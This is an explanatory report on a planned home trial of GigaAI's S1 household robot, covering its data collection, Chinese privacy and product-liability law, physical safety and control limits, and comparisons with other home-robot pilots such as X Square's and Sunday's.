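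A family could use the data usage on its internet router to tell whether the robot was uploading all its video or only short clips, although the figure would not show what was in the files. If an S1 had four cameras, each producing compressed video at two megabits a second, uploading everything for eight hours would use about 29 gigabytes a day. Uploading only a one-minute clip from each camera for each of two failures would use about 120 megabytes.

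### Why recordings from homes are valuable

A real home can contain things that nobody would think to put in a training center, such as a pan with a loose handle, a rice cooker that opens from the side, or a cupboard with a child lock. If a robot tries to open the locked cupboard and fails, the attempt provides an example of a problem its developers may never have considered.

A person's response can be just as useful. If somebody says "not that one, the blue one", the robot records the misunderstanding together with its correction. If the person opens the lock by hand, the cameras may record how to do it. The developers would still have to translate the hand movements into gripper movements, so a family's correction is less precise than one from an engineer who moves the robot's arms directly.

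Companies can also record housework without a robot, as GigaAI does with its handheld gripper and first-person camera. These methods cannot fully replace the joint, torque and touch data that real robots produce, according to *机器人缺数据，奥比中光当上了"卖铲人"* (郑, 2026), an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 about a maker of such equipment.

There is already a large market for recordings of ordinary chores. 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* (November 2026) reports that Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that has people wear cameras while they cook, fold clothes and clean, grew from $1 million to $250 million in a year. A household in the free trial would therefore be giving GigaAI something that other companies pay for. The Maxinsights figures don't establish the price of an hour of S1 data, which would include failures and might need a lot of editing.

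### How many hours could 100 robots record?

A robot-hour is one hour of recorded operation by one robot. If each robot in the free household trial worked eight hours a day, its full stated battery life, for an assumed 90 days, the total would be

$$
100 \times 8 \times 90 = 72{,}000 \text{ robot-hours.}
$$

That is about 7 per cent of the million hours GigaAI aims to accumulate by the end of 2026. It is an upper limit for a trial of that length unless families recharge the robots during the day, and few families have eight hours of housework a day for a robot that can do seven chores. If each robot did ten eight-minute chores a day, it would work for 80 minutes, and the trial would produce 12,000 robot-hours over the same 90 days, or 1.2 per cent of the target.

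The percentages compare unlike things, because the million hours include recordings made without a robot. Real robots supplied 55 per cent of the hours in the cleaned data for GigaBrain-0.7. If they supplied the same share of the million hours, 72,000 hours would be about 13 per cent of the real-robot part. The 72,000 hours would also be three and a half times the 20,536 real-robot hours in the GigaBrain-0.7 data, though the company would discard some of the new recordings during cleaning.

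Most of this contribution would come too late for the 2026 target. The robots would have had to start work in families' homes by 3 October to complete 90 days before the end of the year, and there was no known delivery by early December. The employee-housing test could have contributed much more. A hundred robots working eight hours a day from the beginning of June would have passed 72,000 hours by the end of August, but GigaAI has not said how many robots were there or how much they worked.

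The company's later plans involve far more than 72,000 hours. According to 智东西, GigaAI intends to train a future model, GigaBrain-3, on ten million hours of video and a million hours of what it calls world-action data, presumably recordings that pair scenes with movements. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would need more than three years to record a million hours. The better reason to put robots in families' homes is that the homes differ, since handing out cameras would be an easier way to gather a large volume of data.

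### Why a new home may be worth more than another month

The best evidence on variety comes from an experiment in *π0.5*. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. They used the same number of different examples for each version, with fewer from each location when there were more locations, which separates the effect of variety from the effect of volume.

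The tests involved putting dishes in a sink, packing things into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations had no data from the test rooms, but it did about as well as a comparison model that was trained in them.

The wheeled robots had recorded only about 400 hours in about 100 homes, or roughly four hours per home. In the 72,000-hour calculation, each Wuhan family's robot would record 720 hours. If the S1 learned in a similar way, it might collect much of the data that helps it in unfamiliar homes during its first days in a flat, and GigaAI would learn more by moving the robot to a new family than by leaving it where it was. But a longer loan would better show whether the robot breaks down, whether people keep using it and how often rare accidents happen.

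However, data from a hundred homes would not be enough on its own. The model performed much worse when the researchers left out its other training material, which included recordings from other robots and pictures from the web. Matching the comparison model's score also did not mean the robot was reliable, because the scores gave credit for partial success. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about half the marks.

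Nasiriany and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated kitchens, with diminishing gains. They trained a model on 17 simple tasks in different numbers of kitchens and tested it in ten others.

| Training kitchens | Floor plans × decorating styles | Success in unseen kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 1 | 29.6% |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 39.6% |
| 2,500 | 50 × 50 | 44.7% |

Using five times as many kitchens added ten percentage points, and the next hundredfold increase added only five. The first gain came entirely from new decoration, because the floor plans stayed the same. GigaAI's world model can already imitate varied decoration. Real flats are more useful for details that are hard to imitate, such as a drawer that sticks or a washing machine wedged into a corner.

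Homes spread across Wuhan, old and new, would probably teach the S1 more than a hundred similar flats in one complex. If people live in the employee housing used for the test, though, they would still bring their own pots, clothes and clutter. In the *π0.5* experiment, more locations also made the robot better at picking up a named object, which the researchers attribute to the new household items in each new home.

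The August text on 中华网 claims that furniture malls have particular advantages in data variety and security. A showroom bedroom does contain less private information than a real one, but it has no dirty plates and its drawers are usually empty, so recordings made there would not replace those from occupied homes.

### What Chinese privacy law requires

The main rules are in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which covers information about people a company can identify. A log of a robot's joint angles might fall outside the law, but the same log is probably covered if it is attached to a family's account, because it then shows when someone in that flat cooks.

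GigaAI may process a person's information only if it has a legal basis. One basis is consent, which must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. Another is that the company needs the information to carry out a contract with that person, so someone who has signed the loan agreement probably does not have to consent again each time she asks the robot to make soup. Keeping a recording of that request to train a general model is a different purpose from carrying it out. The Han Kun lawyers warn companies not to treat a ticked box about improving the product as permission to collect everything and train on it indefinitely. They recommend separate controls for uploading images, analysing voice clips, training on a user's interactions and remembering that user over the long term.

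Before a company starts collecting personal information, it must tell people in clear language what it will collect, why and how, how long it will keep the information, and how they can exercise their rights. It must keep the information no longer than the purpose requires. GigaAI has not announced how long it will keep the data, but the period should appear in the papers a family receives before its robot starts work. If tenants in the Optics Valley apartments already live with S1s, they should have received such a notice and could show it to a journalist.

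The law also limits collection to the minimum that the purpose requires. For example, the promotional video shows the S1 cleaning a toilet, which it needs cameras to do. If a person walks in while it is cleaning, the robot does not need to keep images of them unless the company can explain what fault those images would help the company find.

The rules are harder to apply if a family wants the robot but refuses to let GigaAI train on its recordings. Under Article 16, a company may not refuse a service because somebody withholds or withdraws consent, unless it needs the information to provide the service. GigaAI could argue that the trial is a test and the recordings are part of it. The family could reply that an S1 can heat soup without anyone keeping the video. GigaAI's argument seems strong for fault reports, since a trial without them would have little point, but much weaker for recordings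 used to train models that it licenses to other firms. There is no known ruling on this point for a home robot.

People can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must make this convenient. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, and deleting a recording is complicated once copies exist. The Han Kun lawyers say copies may remain on the robot and in cloud databases, labelling platforms, training sets, backups and logs. Removing a recording from a trained neural network is harder still, because the network does not store it as a file that somebody can erase. The lawyers suggest that the company consider retraining the model, editing it or blocking certain outputs, and at least prove that it has stopped using the data. A family with doubts would do better to refuse training use at the start than to withdraw consent after the next model is released.

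Other rules depend on who receives the data. A labelling contractor may use the data only as its agreement with GigaAI allows, and GigaAI has to supervise the work. If the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center wanted recordings for its own research, GigaAI would have to tell the family the center's name and get separate consent, meaning agreement to that particular transfer and not just to the terms as a whole. If GigaAI merged or went bankrupt, the firm that took over the data would take on GigaAI's obligations and need new consent to use the data for a different purpose.

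Sensitive information, such as health or biometric identification data, has stronger protection, including a requirement for separate consent. The Han Kun lawyers say a picture that includes a face is not automatically biometric information. The risk rises considerably if the software extracts facial features to identify someone. An S1 that only avoids bumping into a grandmother might not need such data, but one that recognizes her face to bring her the right pills would combine biometric and health information.

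Since 15 July 2026, China has also had interim rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. They apply to products that offer the public continuing emotional interaction, and they require companies to get separate consent before training models on sensitive information from those conversations. A robot that only does chores would probably fall outside these rules, but they could apply if GigaAI promoted the S1 as a companion. Some people want more than chores from it, like the 75-year-old couple who hoped it would chat with them.

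### People who did not sign

Suppose a couple signs the loan agreement and lives with the husband's mother and a six-year-old daughter. A neighbour comes for lunch, and the daughter's eight-year-old schoolfriend comes to play. While the S1 clears the table, its cameras can see all six people.

The grandmother is an adult, so her son cannot consent for her just by signing the form. She needs her own explanation in language she understands, and she has to be able to refuse. If she refuses, GigaAI could try to exclude her from its recordings, but that would be difficult in a flat where she spends the whole day, so the family might have to return the robot.

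The law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, and a company needs a guardian's consent to process it. The couple can consent for their daughter but not for her friend, whose parents may not know there is a robot in the flat. Only the ordinary rules would apply to a 15-year-old.

The neighbour has no contract with GigaAI, so the company cannot rely on the couple's agreement to record her. Staying for lunch is not clear evidence of informed consent either, particularly if she does not realize that the robot beside the sink may be saving video. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（一）* (2026), an earlier article by the same lawyers, argues that one click on a privacy policy cannot cover a device that senses continuously in a room full of people. It suggests status lights, spoken notices and recording only when triggered.

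For homes, their later article adds a guest mode, a physical cover for the cameras, remote viewing that is off by default, and a single control for deleting the data. The neighbour can see from a light that the robot is recording, but that doesn't mean she has consented. A guest mode would solve more of the problem if it let the S1 keep clearing the table without saving or uploading anything.

Somebody has to remember to switch it on, though. The robot could detect visitors automatically, but if it did so by comparing their faces with the family's, the privacy measure would itself involve processing biometric information. Blurring every face before upload would avoid that comparison, but it would not disguise voices, and somebody who knew which flat the recording came from could still guess who was in it. A sensible compromise for the trial would be to save nothing by default and let an adult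 approve individual clips of failures, although GigaAI would then lose any failures that nobody approved.

A long loan makes the problem worse, because details that reveal little on their own can be combined to show a household's routine. Three months of task records can show when the grandmother wakes, when the parents leave for work and when nobody is at home.

### Security standards and a flaw in another company's robots

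Consent offers little protection if a stranger can break into the system. A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *General requirements for information security of service robots* (2025), took effect on 1 October 2025 and covers household robots. It is only recommended, so GigaAI does not have to follow it unless another rule or a contract makes it binding. The company is not known to have said whether the S1 complies.

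According to *From Perception to Action*, a summary by VicOne, which sells robot security products, the standard covers the robot, the phone or other device that controls it, and the servers behind both. An annex describes five levels of protection. The lowest covers basics such as access to the robot's ports and sensitive data. The third includes protection against replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine command and sends it again. The highest covers attacks on what the robot perceives and does. The levels are guidance, and a robot does not have to reach a particular level before it is sold.

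The same article describes a flaw in the management platform of Pudu Robotics, whose robots make deliveries in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. A security researcher disclosed the flaw in August 2025. The platform required users to log in but reportedly did not check which robots each user had permission to control, so an attacker with a login could have viewed the company's robots, changed their settings and redirected their deliveries. Pudu has since fixed the flaw.

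No flaw of this kind is known in the S1, but GigaAI will presumably manage its robots through a central system too. A similar mistake there could let one user send commands to another family's robot and, if the system also carried video, see into the home. Encryption alone would not prevent this, since the servers would treat the intruder as a legitimate user. An independent tester could check for the flaw by logging in as one household and trying to reach another household's robot, with permission from both.

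More rules are coming. Li and Zhou (2026) report in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* that a national committee published a draft revision of the standard on 17 June 2026, with new requirements for AI. They describe the changes as nonbinding but likely to influence enforcement. USITO (2026) lists a draft on AI involving minors in the same batch, with comments due by 16 August. In February, 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) reported a framework of standards for humanoid robots, with one part on how companies handle data from collection onwards and another on safety and ethics. But such a framework mostly lists standards that people still have to write. An official on the committee behind the humanoid framework told 杨 (2026), a reporter for an electronics newspaper, that the committee presented its research progress on the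 safety part in July.

Households can already ask for a local-data mode like the one available on some simpler machines. Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reported in October that this mode lets the Chinese company's Romo 2 keep working offline. A vacuum cleaner needs far less computing power than a robot that folds shirts. GigaAI could offer the same choice only if the S1 can do its chores using only its onboard computer, and the company has not said whether that is possible.

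## What protects children, older people and pets?

The only physical safeguard GigaAI has described for the S1 is a control system that stops the robot when it touches a child or a pet. This could make some collisions gentler, but it would not stop hot soup from spilling. The free household trial needs more protection than the employee-housing test because it is aimed at families with older people, children or pets.

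A factory can fence off a robot, but 人民日报海外版 reported in November that an older person, a child or a pet may enter a home robot's working area at any time. *WAIC观察｜机器人进家* (胡, 2026) quotes an industry view that a mistake in a factory spoils a part at worst, while one in a home may injure somebody.

### How the robot could hurt someone

The 1.67-metre-tall S1 rolls almost silently, so somebody with poor hearing may not notice it coming. Chen Yihao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told 房 and colleagues that a large humanoid relying only on preset movements cannot sense people or pets approaching from behind or the side. GigaAI has not said whether the S1's cameras would detect a cat lying behind the wheels.

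The arms are a separate danger. Sun Tao of Tianjin University explained in the same article that most humanoids drive their arms rigidly to a set position. If the vision system is off by a few centimetres, the arm can hit something with a force of tens of kilograms. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, alleged that one of its robots had malfunctioned and left a quarter-inch-deep gouge in a steel refrigerator door. Even a much weaker arm could trap a toddler's fingers in the gripper, the bend of the elbow, or between the robot and a cupboard door.

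A child might also hang from an outstretched arm and tip the robot over. Suppose the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 25 centimetres behind the front edge of its base. A 30-kilogram child hanging 60 centimetres in front of that edge would tip it, because 30 × 60 is more than 70 × 25. These figures are invented, but GigaAI could easily repeat the calculation with the real ones.

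Food and knives can injure people even if the robot never touches anyone. A two-year-old is about as tall as a kitchen counter, so a bowl that slips from the gripper could spill on the child's head. Oneindia's *China Launches AI Robot Maid Capable Of Cooking, Mopping, Folding Clothes* reports that the promotional video shows the S1 chopping vegetables and frying eggs. The June demonstration included neither task. GigaAI could rule out knives and the stove during the trial, but it has not said whether it will.

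Even a stationary robot can be dangerous for someone unsteady on their feet. If it stops in a corridor at night, a person with a walking frame may have to squeeze past it or turn round in a narrow space. They may also grab the robot for support, and it could roll away.

### How compliant control works

eWeek reports GigaAI's statement that a "compliant control mechanism" immediately freezes the S1's movement on contact with children or pets. The company has not explained the mechanism. Robots commonly detect contact by comparing the turning force, or torque, in each joint with the torque that the planned movement should need:

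$$
\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{measured}}-\tau_{\text{expected}},\qquad \text{stop if }|\tau_{\text{contact}}|>\tau_{\text{limit}}
$$

The robot can measure the torque with a sensor or estimate it from the motor's electric current. If the shoulder needs 12 newton-metres to lift a plate and the motor is producing 25, something is probably pushing against the arm.

If the torque limit is too low, the robot will stop whenever a plate is heavier than expected or a microwave door sticks, but if it is too high, the robot will hurt people before it stops. The same limit also gives less protection closer to the joint. With a limit of 10 newton-metres at the shoulder, the robot would stop at a push of about 17 newtons on a hand 60 centimetres away, but only at 67 newtons, roughly the weight of a seven-kilogram object, on a point 15 centimetres from the joint.

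A "compliant" arm usually also gives way like a spring. The force it exerts is then roughly its stiffness multiplied by its distance from its target. If a child's shoulder stops the arm three centimetres short, a soft arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pushes with 6 newtons. A rigid arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre would push with 300 newtons, or about 30 kilograms of force, which is consistent with Sun's warning about tens of kilograms.

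The check also has to run much faster than the software that plans chores. GigaBrain-0.7 predicts about 1.7 seconds of movement at a time, during which an arm moving at half a metre a second would travel 85 centimetres. The stop should therefore be built into the robot's low-level motor control, which can react within milliseconds.

The S1 cannot tell from a torque reading whether it has touched a child or a chair. GigaAI may mean that the robot stops at any unexpected contact, which would protect older people just as well as children and pets. But if the robot uses its cameras to decide whether it has touched a child or a pet, it may protect older people less, and it might not protect a child hidden under a blanket at all. Stopping at any unexpected contact would be safer, though it would interrupt more chores.

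### Hazards that remain after the robot stops

| Hazard | Would stopping on contact help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The arm or base hits someone | Partly: it limits the push after the first impact | Low speed, padding, sensors that detect people before contact |
| A finger is trapped | Only if the robot also opens its gripper or backs away | Covered joints, a release that works without power |
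| The robot tips over | No | A heavy, wide base and limits on reach and load |
| Hot food or glass falls | No | Lids, small loads, keeping children out of the kitchen |
| A knife cuts someone | Hardly: a sharp blade needs little force | No knives during the trial |
| The robot blocks a passage | No, and the stop may cause the blockage | A way to push it aside, and a safe place to park |

A frozen arm may keep squeezing a trapped finger. Cutting the power isn't always safe either, because an arm without brakes would sag and could drop what it is holding. GigaAI has not said whether the S1 backs away after contact, or how it determines when it is safe to start moving again.

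Chen's team is developing an electronic skin that stops a robot when it is touched anywhere on its body, and ultrasonic sensors, like a car's parking sensors, that slow it down before it reaches someone. Both would help, but there is no sign that the S1 has either.

Some accidents can be prevented only if the robot understands the situation. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* separates semantic, physical and operational safety, and gives the example of a model recognizing that a child near an electrical outlet is in danger. Stopping on contact is physical safety, but keeping hot soup away from the edge of the table when a toddler is in the room requires semantic safety. GigaAI has published no tests of the S1's semantic safety.

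### Missing limits and unfinished standards

By early December 2026, GigaAI was not known to have published a force limit, a speed limit or a safety certificate for the S1, or to have described an emergency stop. The robot probably has a stop button, since engineers need one during testing, but a family would have to know where it is and whether someone lying on the floor could reach it. The company's August text on 中华网 lists the safety of older people and children among the difficulties of real homes but gives no limits.

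The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and handle objects, so it fits the S1 well. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, design them out where possible, add protective measures for the rest and warn users about any remaining risks. It also covers harm to domestic animals where appropriate. A revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, adds commercial service robots and addresses the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. In June 2026 it was still a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained current.

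Industrial standards are more specific about force. The Robot Report says the revised ISO 10218 for industrial robots incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. That specification allowed a sustained force of up to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. These limits are for adult workers, so GigaAI would need lower ones for a small child or a frail 85-year-old.

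China issued its first six national standards for humanoids in October 2026. A drafter told Beijing Daily that the suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres a second, about half an adult's strolling pace. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, so this limit would help considerably. The standards also call for a success rate of at least 90 per cent when robots grasp rigid objects with one arm. A robot that barely met this standard could fail one grasp in ten, which would be worrying if the object were a hot dish.

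| Standard or plan | Status in early December 2026 | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Current in June 2026, with a revision awaiting approval | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Approved, taking effect on 1 April 2027 | No, they are recommended |
| Chinese standards for humanoids' electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design | Proposed projects | Not yet, but they would be mandatory once in force |
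| China's draft guide to humanoid standards | Draft, with at least 100 key standards planned by 2028 | No, it is a plan |

*首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), from the trade site RFID世界网, confirms that the six standards are recommended. The mandatory ones are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), which opened comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start nine standards projects. If GigaAI delivers robots to families in early 2027, they will almost certainly arrive before any of the mandatory standards take effect.

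The ethics standard would also require a user to confirm intimate physical interaction and each robot to carry a unique code that nobody could alter, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The code would help investigators identify the robot after an accident, but they would also need records of what it was doing.

### Who would be liable for an injury?

Under Article 1202 of China's Civil Code, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. The injured person does not need a contract with the manufacturer, so the parents of a visiting child could claim on the child's behalf. Chinese law treats pets as property, so a family could claim a vet's bill as property damage.

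The claimant still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, defines a defect as an unreasonable danger, or a failure to meet a national or industry safety standard where one exists. An S1 that tipped over when a child pulled its arm would probably count as unreasonably dangerous in a home with children. If the parents had ignored a clear warning and let the child climb on it, a court could reduce the compensation.

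Lending the S1 free of charge probably does not reduce GigaAI's responsibility much, though no Chinese court is known to have decided such a case for a home humanoid. The Product Quality Law covers products made for sale and excuses a manufacturer that has not put its product into circulation, so GigaAI might argue that the S1s in the free household trial are test machines it has neither sold nor released. That argument looks weak because GigaAI is developing the S1 as a commercial product and would be handing it to ordinary consumers. Regulations in force since July 2024 under the consumer protection law also require businesses to ensure the safety of goods they provide free of charge, including for trial use.

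The law also excuses a manufacturer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. GigaAI might use this defence if a neural network caused the robot to move in a way that no test had predicted. The defence would be unlikely to work for tipping or trapped fingers, which engineers already know how to test for. A clause in the loan agreement that excluded liability for personal injury would be void under Article 506 of the Civil Code.

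After an accident, the hardest part for a family may be proving what happened. GigaAI would probably hold the motor and camera records, which might not include video if the robot saved none to protect the family's privacy. One solution is for the robot to keep only the last minute of data, continually overwriting it, and to save that minute when it detects an impact or someone presses the stop button.

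The same liability rules apply to the employee-housing test. If a housing operator bought those robots, GigaAI would still be liable for defects, and the operator might also be liable if, for example, it ignored a tenant's report of a fault.

### What 100 homes can prove

Suppose the free household trial ends without a serious injury in any of its 100 homes. Let $p$ be the risk of at least one serious injury in a home over the whole trial, and assume that it is the same in every home and that accidents in different homes are independent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a trial with no injuries would still happen one time in twenty:

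$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-p)^{100}&=0.05\\
p&=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.0295
\end{aligned}
$$

Even if nobody were seriously injured in the 100 homes, the risk could still be as high as about 3 per cent per home. At that rate, if GigaAI then put robots into 10,000 similar homes for the same length of time, there would be serious injuries in about 300. The true risk could be far lower, but the trial would be too small to show it. To lower the upper bound to one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 homes without a serious injury.

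The bound is weaker for the people most at risk. If 50 of the homes had an older resident, a clean record in those homes would leave an upper bound of 5.8 per cent. If the loan lasted 90 days and the risk stayed constant, the 3 per cent bound would correspond to about 11 per cent over a year. The homes are also not fully independent, because one bad software update could make every robot dangerous on the same day.

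GigaAI could learn much more from near misses than from injuries alone. If it recorded every unexpected contact, dropped dish and wobble, along with who was nearby, 100 homes might produce hundreds of useful reports. Forty dropped hot dishes would be a good reason to stop the robot from carrying hot food, even if nobody had been burned.

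## How does the plan compare with other home-robot pilots?

By early December 2026, no company was known to have 100 humanoid robots living with ordinary families. X Square Robot had sent robots on cleaning visits to about 200 homes, and the American company Sunday had placed its robot, Memo, in 20. GigaAI's free household trial would be five times the size of Sunday's, but Sunday's robots have already worked in homes, and the company has published some results.

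### Robots that visit with a cleaner

X Square started its service in March 2026 with 58.com, a Chinese platform for hiring household help. Customers in Shenzhen and Beijing pay 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a cleaner, a robot and an engineer. About 200 households had booked a visit by June, according to the AFP story in Citizen Digital, and no later count is known.

The robot, the Quanta X1 Pro, has two arms, grippers and wheels, like the S1. In the Beijing flat that AFP describes, the engineer helped it through the door, and it used its cameras to look for things to tidy. It picked up rubbish and folded clothes from the sofa while the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor. Folding one pair of trousers took several minutes. Lin said the robot had reduced her workload a bit. Tan Pei, a customer who had booked it to see what it could do, found it imperfect but was surprised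 by how well it folded the trousers. In Shenzhen, Geekspin reported, the robots wiped tables, tied rubbish bags and helped with bedsheets, while the cleaners handled anything that required judgment.

The price is weak evidence of what people would pay for a robot. 梁 (2026), in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, explains that 149 yuan corresponds to a full cleaning visit by a person. The customer effectively gets the robot and its engineer free, as a Wuhan family would get its robot. In return, X Square gets to try its robot in an unfamiliar home. Its engineer Hu Bowen told AFP that data from such places is very helpful for the robot's development.

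If each of the 200 households booked one visit, the visits would total at most 600 hours of robot work. A hundred S1s doing 80 minutes of chores a day would exceed that within five days, but in half as many homes.

X Square has been more specific about data than GigaAI. The engineer switches the robot on only if the customer agrees, and the company promises to remove identifying details from the raw data and not to share it with third parties. 梁, whose article is very favourable to X Square, doesn't explain how the company removes those details, which is hard to do well with video of somebody's living room. The right to refuse matters more in X Square's pilot than it might in Wuhan, because X Square's customers still get a clean flat if they refuse the robot, while a Wuhan family that refuses recording might not get an S1 at all.

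The engineer also makes the visits safer. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that robots still need supervision by people who can trigger an emergency stop. On an X Square visit, an employee who knows the machine supervises it. In a Wuhan flat, a parent or grandparent would usually have to do this, unless GigaAI sends staff or watches remotely.

An engineer in the room also makes it harder to judge how well the robot would work alone. 梁 writes that such a robot may need remote help, leave slippers in the kitchen, or stop halfway through wiping a table to "think". An engineer can deal with these problems before the customer has to. X Square has not published how often its staff step in.

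Such visits are no longer confined to China. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes a San Francisco company that offers home cleaning with humanoids.

### Who complained about slow robots?

The best-known complaints in the coverage of the S1 are probably about a different robot. Shen and Du wrote in Global Times that the robot could take more than five minutes to tidy four books and often took more than ten to fold one garment. It also moved very slowly and sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug.

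They attribute all this to unnamed media reports on robots' housekeeping services, and no earlier article with the same figures is known. A few paragraphs earlier, they quote Li Yonglu's remarks on household robots from the Chinese magazine Vista, so the complaints may come from the same article.

X Square's service is the most likely source. The public had been able to book it since March, and AFP also saw its robot fold slowly, taking "several minutes" for a pair of trousers. But that doesn't match "over ten", and the users may have tried another company's robot.

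Even if the complaints were about X Square, they would be poor evidence about the S1, because folding speed varies greatly between robots. *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a summary of a Business Insider report, said in August that some home robots still needed several minutes per garment and could fail with unfamiliar clothes. In July tests by the company Sunday, its Memo robot typically folded a pair of trousers in just over two minutes.

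### Robots placed to record data

OneRobotics, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, is using robots in household settings mainly to collect data. In May 2026 it announced a deal worth 45 million yuan (about $6.6 million) to help gather recordings of household chores, elder care and shops. tech360.tv reported that its OneRo H1 robots (unrelated to GigaAI's Maker H01) would store, tidy and fetch things in kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms and on balconies. The company has not announced how many homes are involved, and it is unclear whether anyone lives in them.

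Pilots designed mainly to produce recordings differ from the Wuhan trial mostly in their priorities. Staff can repeat a chore fifty times, move the cup between attempts and throw away bad takes. The people in the room can be employees who have agreed to be filmed, which avoids most of the consent problems of recording a family and its visitors. A family trial produces messier recordings, but someone in the home actually wants the cup moved and will notice if it ends up in the wrong cupboard. GigaAI's employee-housing test could be either type, since it is unclear whether the flats are occupied.

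In August, OneRobotics also signed an agreement with 58.com, X Square's partner. Gasgoo's *OneRobotics, 58.com Reach Deep Cooperation* (2026) lists real-world data sharing, robot deployment and staff training among the agreement's aims, and says the companies will explore collecting data on human interaction in daily life. The agreement does not mean 58.com will pass on recordings from X Square's visits, which X Square has promised not to share. But a customer who books through 58.com now has good reason to ask which company's robot is coming and which promises apply to it.

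### The operator behind 1X's NEO

The Norwegian-American company 1X is selling its robot, NEO, which walks on two legs and has a soft body. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026. Customers pay a $200 deposit, then either $20,000 or $499 a month.

It is unclear whether any customer had received a NEO by early December. On 9 October, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described the robot as available for pre-order. Later that month, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026), announced that humanoids had "finally" come to people's flats, though its summary says only that NEO is on sale. No count of deliveries is known. As with the Wuhan robots, headlines have claimed more than the evidence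 supports about whether anybody has one at home.

1X plans to rely on teleoperation at first because its NEO robot cannot yet work fully on its own. An operator in a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the movements of the operator's arms and hands.

When 1X's software cannot do a chore, a person can finish it by operating the robot remotely. The customer gets a finished chore, and the company gets a recording of the chore done correctly with the robot's body. *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*, a page by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that 1X trains its models on chores done this way.

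The customer, however, has to let a stranger look around the home, which Mielnik notes has raised doubts about privacy. This is more intrusive than recording a failed chore for later review, because the operator watches live and can move the robot. Teleoperation also makes the robot hard to evaluate. An owner delighted with how NEO loads the dishwasher may be praising the operator's work, and a visitor who didn't know about the operator's headset would greatly overestimate the software.

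There is little independent evidence. Mchunu's article relies on the manufacturer's data, not on a test of the robot. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) was impressed by NEO's hands, which have touch sensors and control how hard they grip, but wrote that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. There is no known independent test of a NEO in a customer's home.

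Unlike GigaAI, 1X publishes the weight of its robot, NEO. It weighs about 30 kilograms and runs for about four hours, according to the manufacturer's figures in Mchunu's article.

Nobody selects NEO households for variety, and the first owners will probably be well-off enthusiasts. The 75-year-old couple who wrote to GigaAI could borrow an unfinished machine, but they might never consider spending $20,000 on one.

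### Sunday's Memo in 20 homes

Sunday's pilot most closely resembles the free household trial and has the best published results. Its robot, Memo, has two arms on a wheeled base, like the S1. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Sunday had opened applications for a "Founding Family" test and would choose 50 households to receive Memo in late 2026.

A year later, Sunday had reached 20 households. It chose them from its waiting list, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026). It was still recruiting on 4 December, so it may yet reach the other 30. Over several weeks in autumn, the robots folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions. Sunday says the robots needed no remote operator for 99.8 per cent of their working time and had no hardware failures.

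These totals are small. Each home had about six sessions of 15 garments. In Sunday's July tests, Memo averaged 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment. If it worked at the same speed in the families' homes, it folded for about 72 hours in total, or less than four hours per home. Even with no hardware failures in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 24 hours of folding. The robots also drove around and charged during those weeks, so they were probably more reliable than that, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how much more.

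The 99.8 per cent figure also needs care, because it is the share of time the robots worked without help. A robot could work unaided the whole time and still fold shirts badly, and Sunday has given no success rate for the 20 homes. At the July speed, the remaining 0.2 per cent is about nine minutes. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there were at least three in 121 sessions. Needing so little help would be a very good result.

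In July, Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reported that the company's model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1 per cent) to fold clothes in homes it had not seen in training. As humanoid.guide points out, all the figures are the company's own, but Sunday fixed the scoring rules in advance, had a second person check each grade and put the videos online. GigaAI has published nothing comparable for the S1.

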